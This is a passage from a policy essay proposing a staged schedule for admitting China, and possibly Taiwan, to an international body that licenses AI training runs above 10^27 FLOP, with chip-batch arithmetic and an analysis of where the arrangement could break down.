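A third choice is to open membership to economies as well as states and settle the order of entry in advance, as WTO members did. Taiwan could join as "Chinese Taipei" on the same day as China or soon after. The founders should prevent either from voting on the other's application. This option is fairer to Taiwan than exclusion, but if Taiwan had to wait for China to join, Beijing could keep it out by never finishing its own application. A deadline for admitting Taiwan would prevent this, though it might also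 persuade Beijing not to join.

### An illustrative entry schedule

The schedule below is an invented example for a body that licenses training runs above 10^27 FLOP. It assumes that the same licensing rules apply to American developers from the first day, because China would be very unlikely to accept limits that applied only to its own companies.

| Stage | What China does | What China receives | If China stops | If the founders stop |
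|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation, three months before the founding | Comments on the draft | Written replies | It loses only its influence on the text | China has given up nothing |
| Observer, months 1–3 | Lists its largest data centres and names an incident contact | A voice in technical meetings, test methods and incident warnings | It keeps what it has learned | They keep the list |
| Technical participant, months 4–9 | Gives notice of runs above the threshold and opens one data centre to inspectors | A vote on test methods and rented computing power | It loses the rented power | They switch the power off but keep what inspectors learned |
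| Provisional member, months 10–18 | Seeks a licence for every run above the threshold and opens all its large data centres | Licences on equal terms, half its reserved votes and chips in batches | It forfeits later batches but keeps the chips it has | They need a listed breach to suspend it |
| Full member, from month 19 | Continues to comply | Its remaining votes, normal chip purchases and a part in the month-36 renegotiation | It leaves with three months' notice | They need two thirds of members to remove it |

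The main decision comes at the end of month nine, when an independent assessor reports whether China has met the published criteria. China then moves up unless two thirds of the members vote to refuse it and give their reasons. By then China will have disclosed some information but will not yet have had to delay or cancel a training run, and the founders will have provided rented computing power, which they can withdraw.

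The founders could choose the size of each chip batch with the threshold in mind. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10^27 FLOP would then take

10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 29 million chip-days,

or about 290,000 chips working for 100 days. A first batch of 30,000 would need more than two and a half years to do it alone. China could combine the batch with chips it already owned, so inspectors would still have to watch its other data centres. A batch small enough to be safe might also be too small to interest Beijing.

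The schedule is most likely to fail in month ten. China would have to let a body founded by its rivals delay China's most advanced models, and the founders would have to ship chips that they could not recover. Either side might ask for one more concession first. Fixing the exchange in advance makes that harder, but a founder that controlled the chips could still hold back a shipment, and a Chinese developer could still start an unlicensed run. The first batch of chips should therefore ship only after inspectors have entered the remaining data centres, and China's licensing duty should lapse if the chips do not arrive within 30 days.
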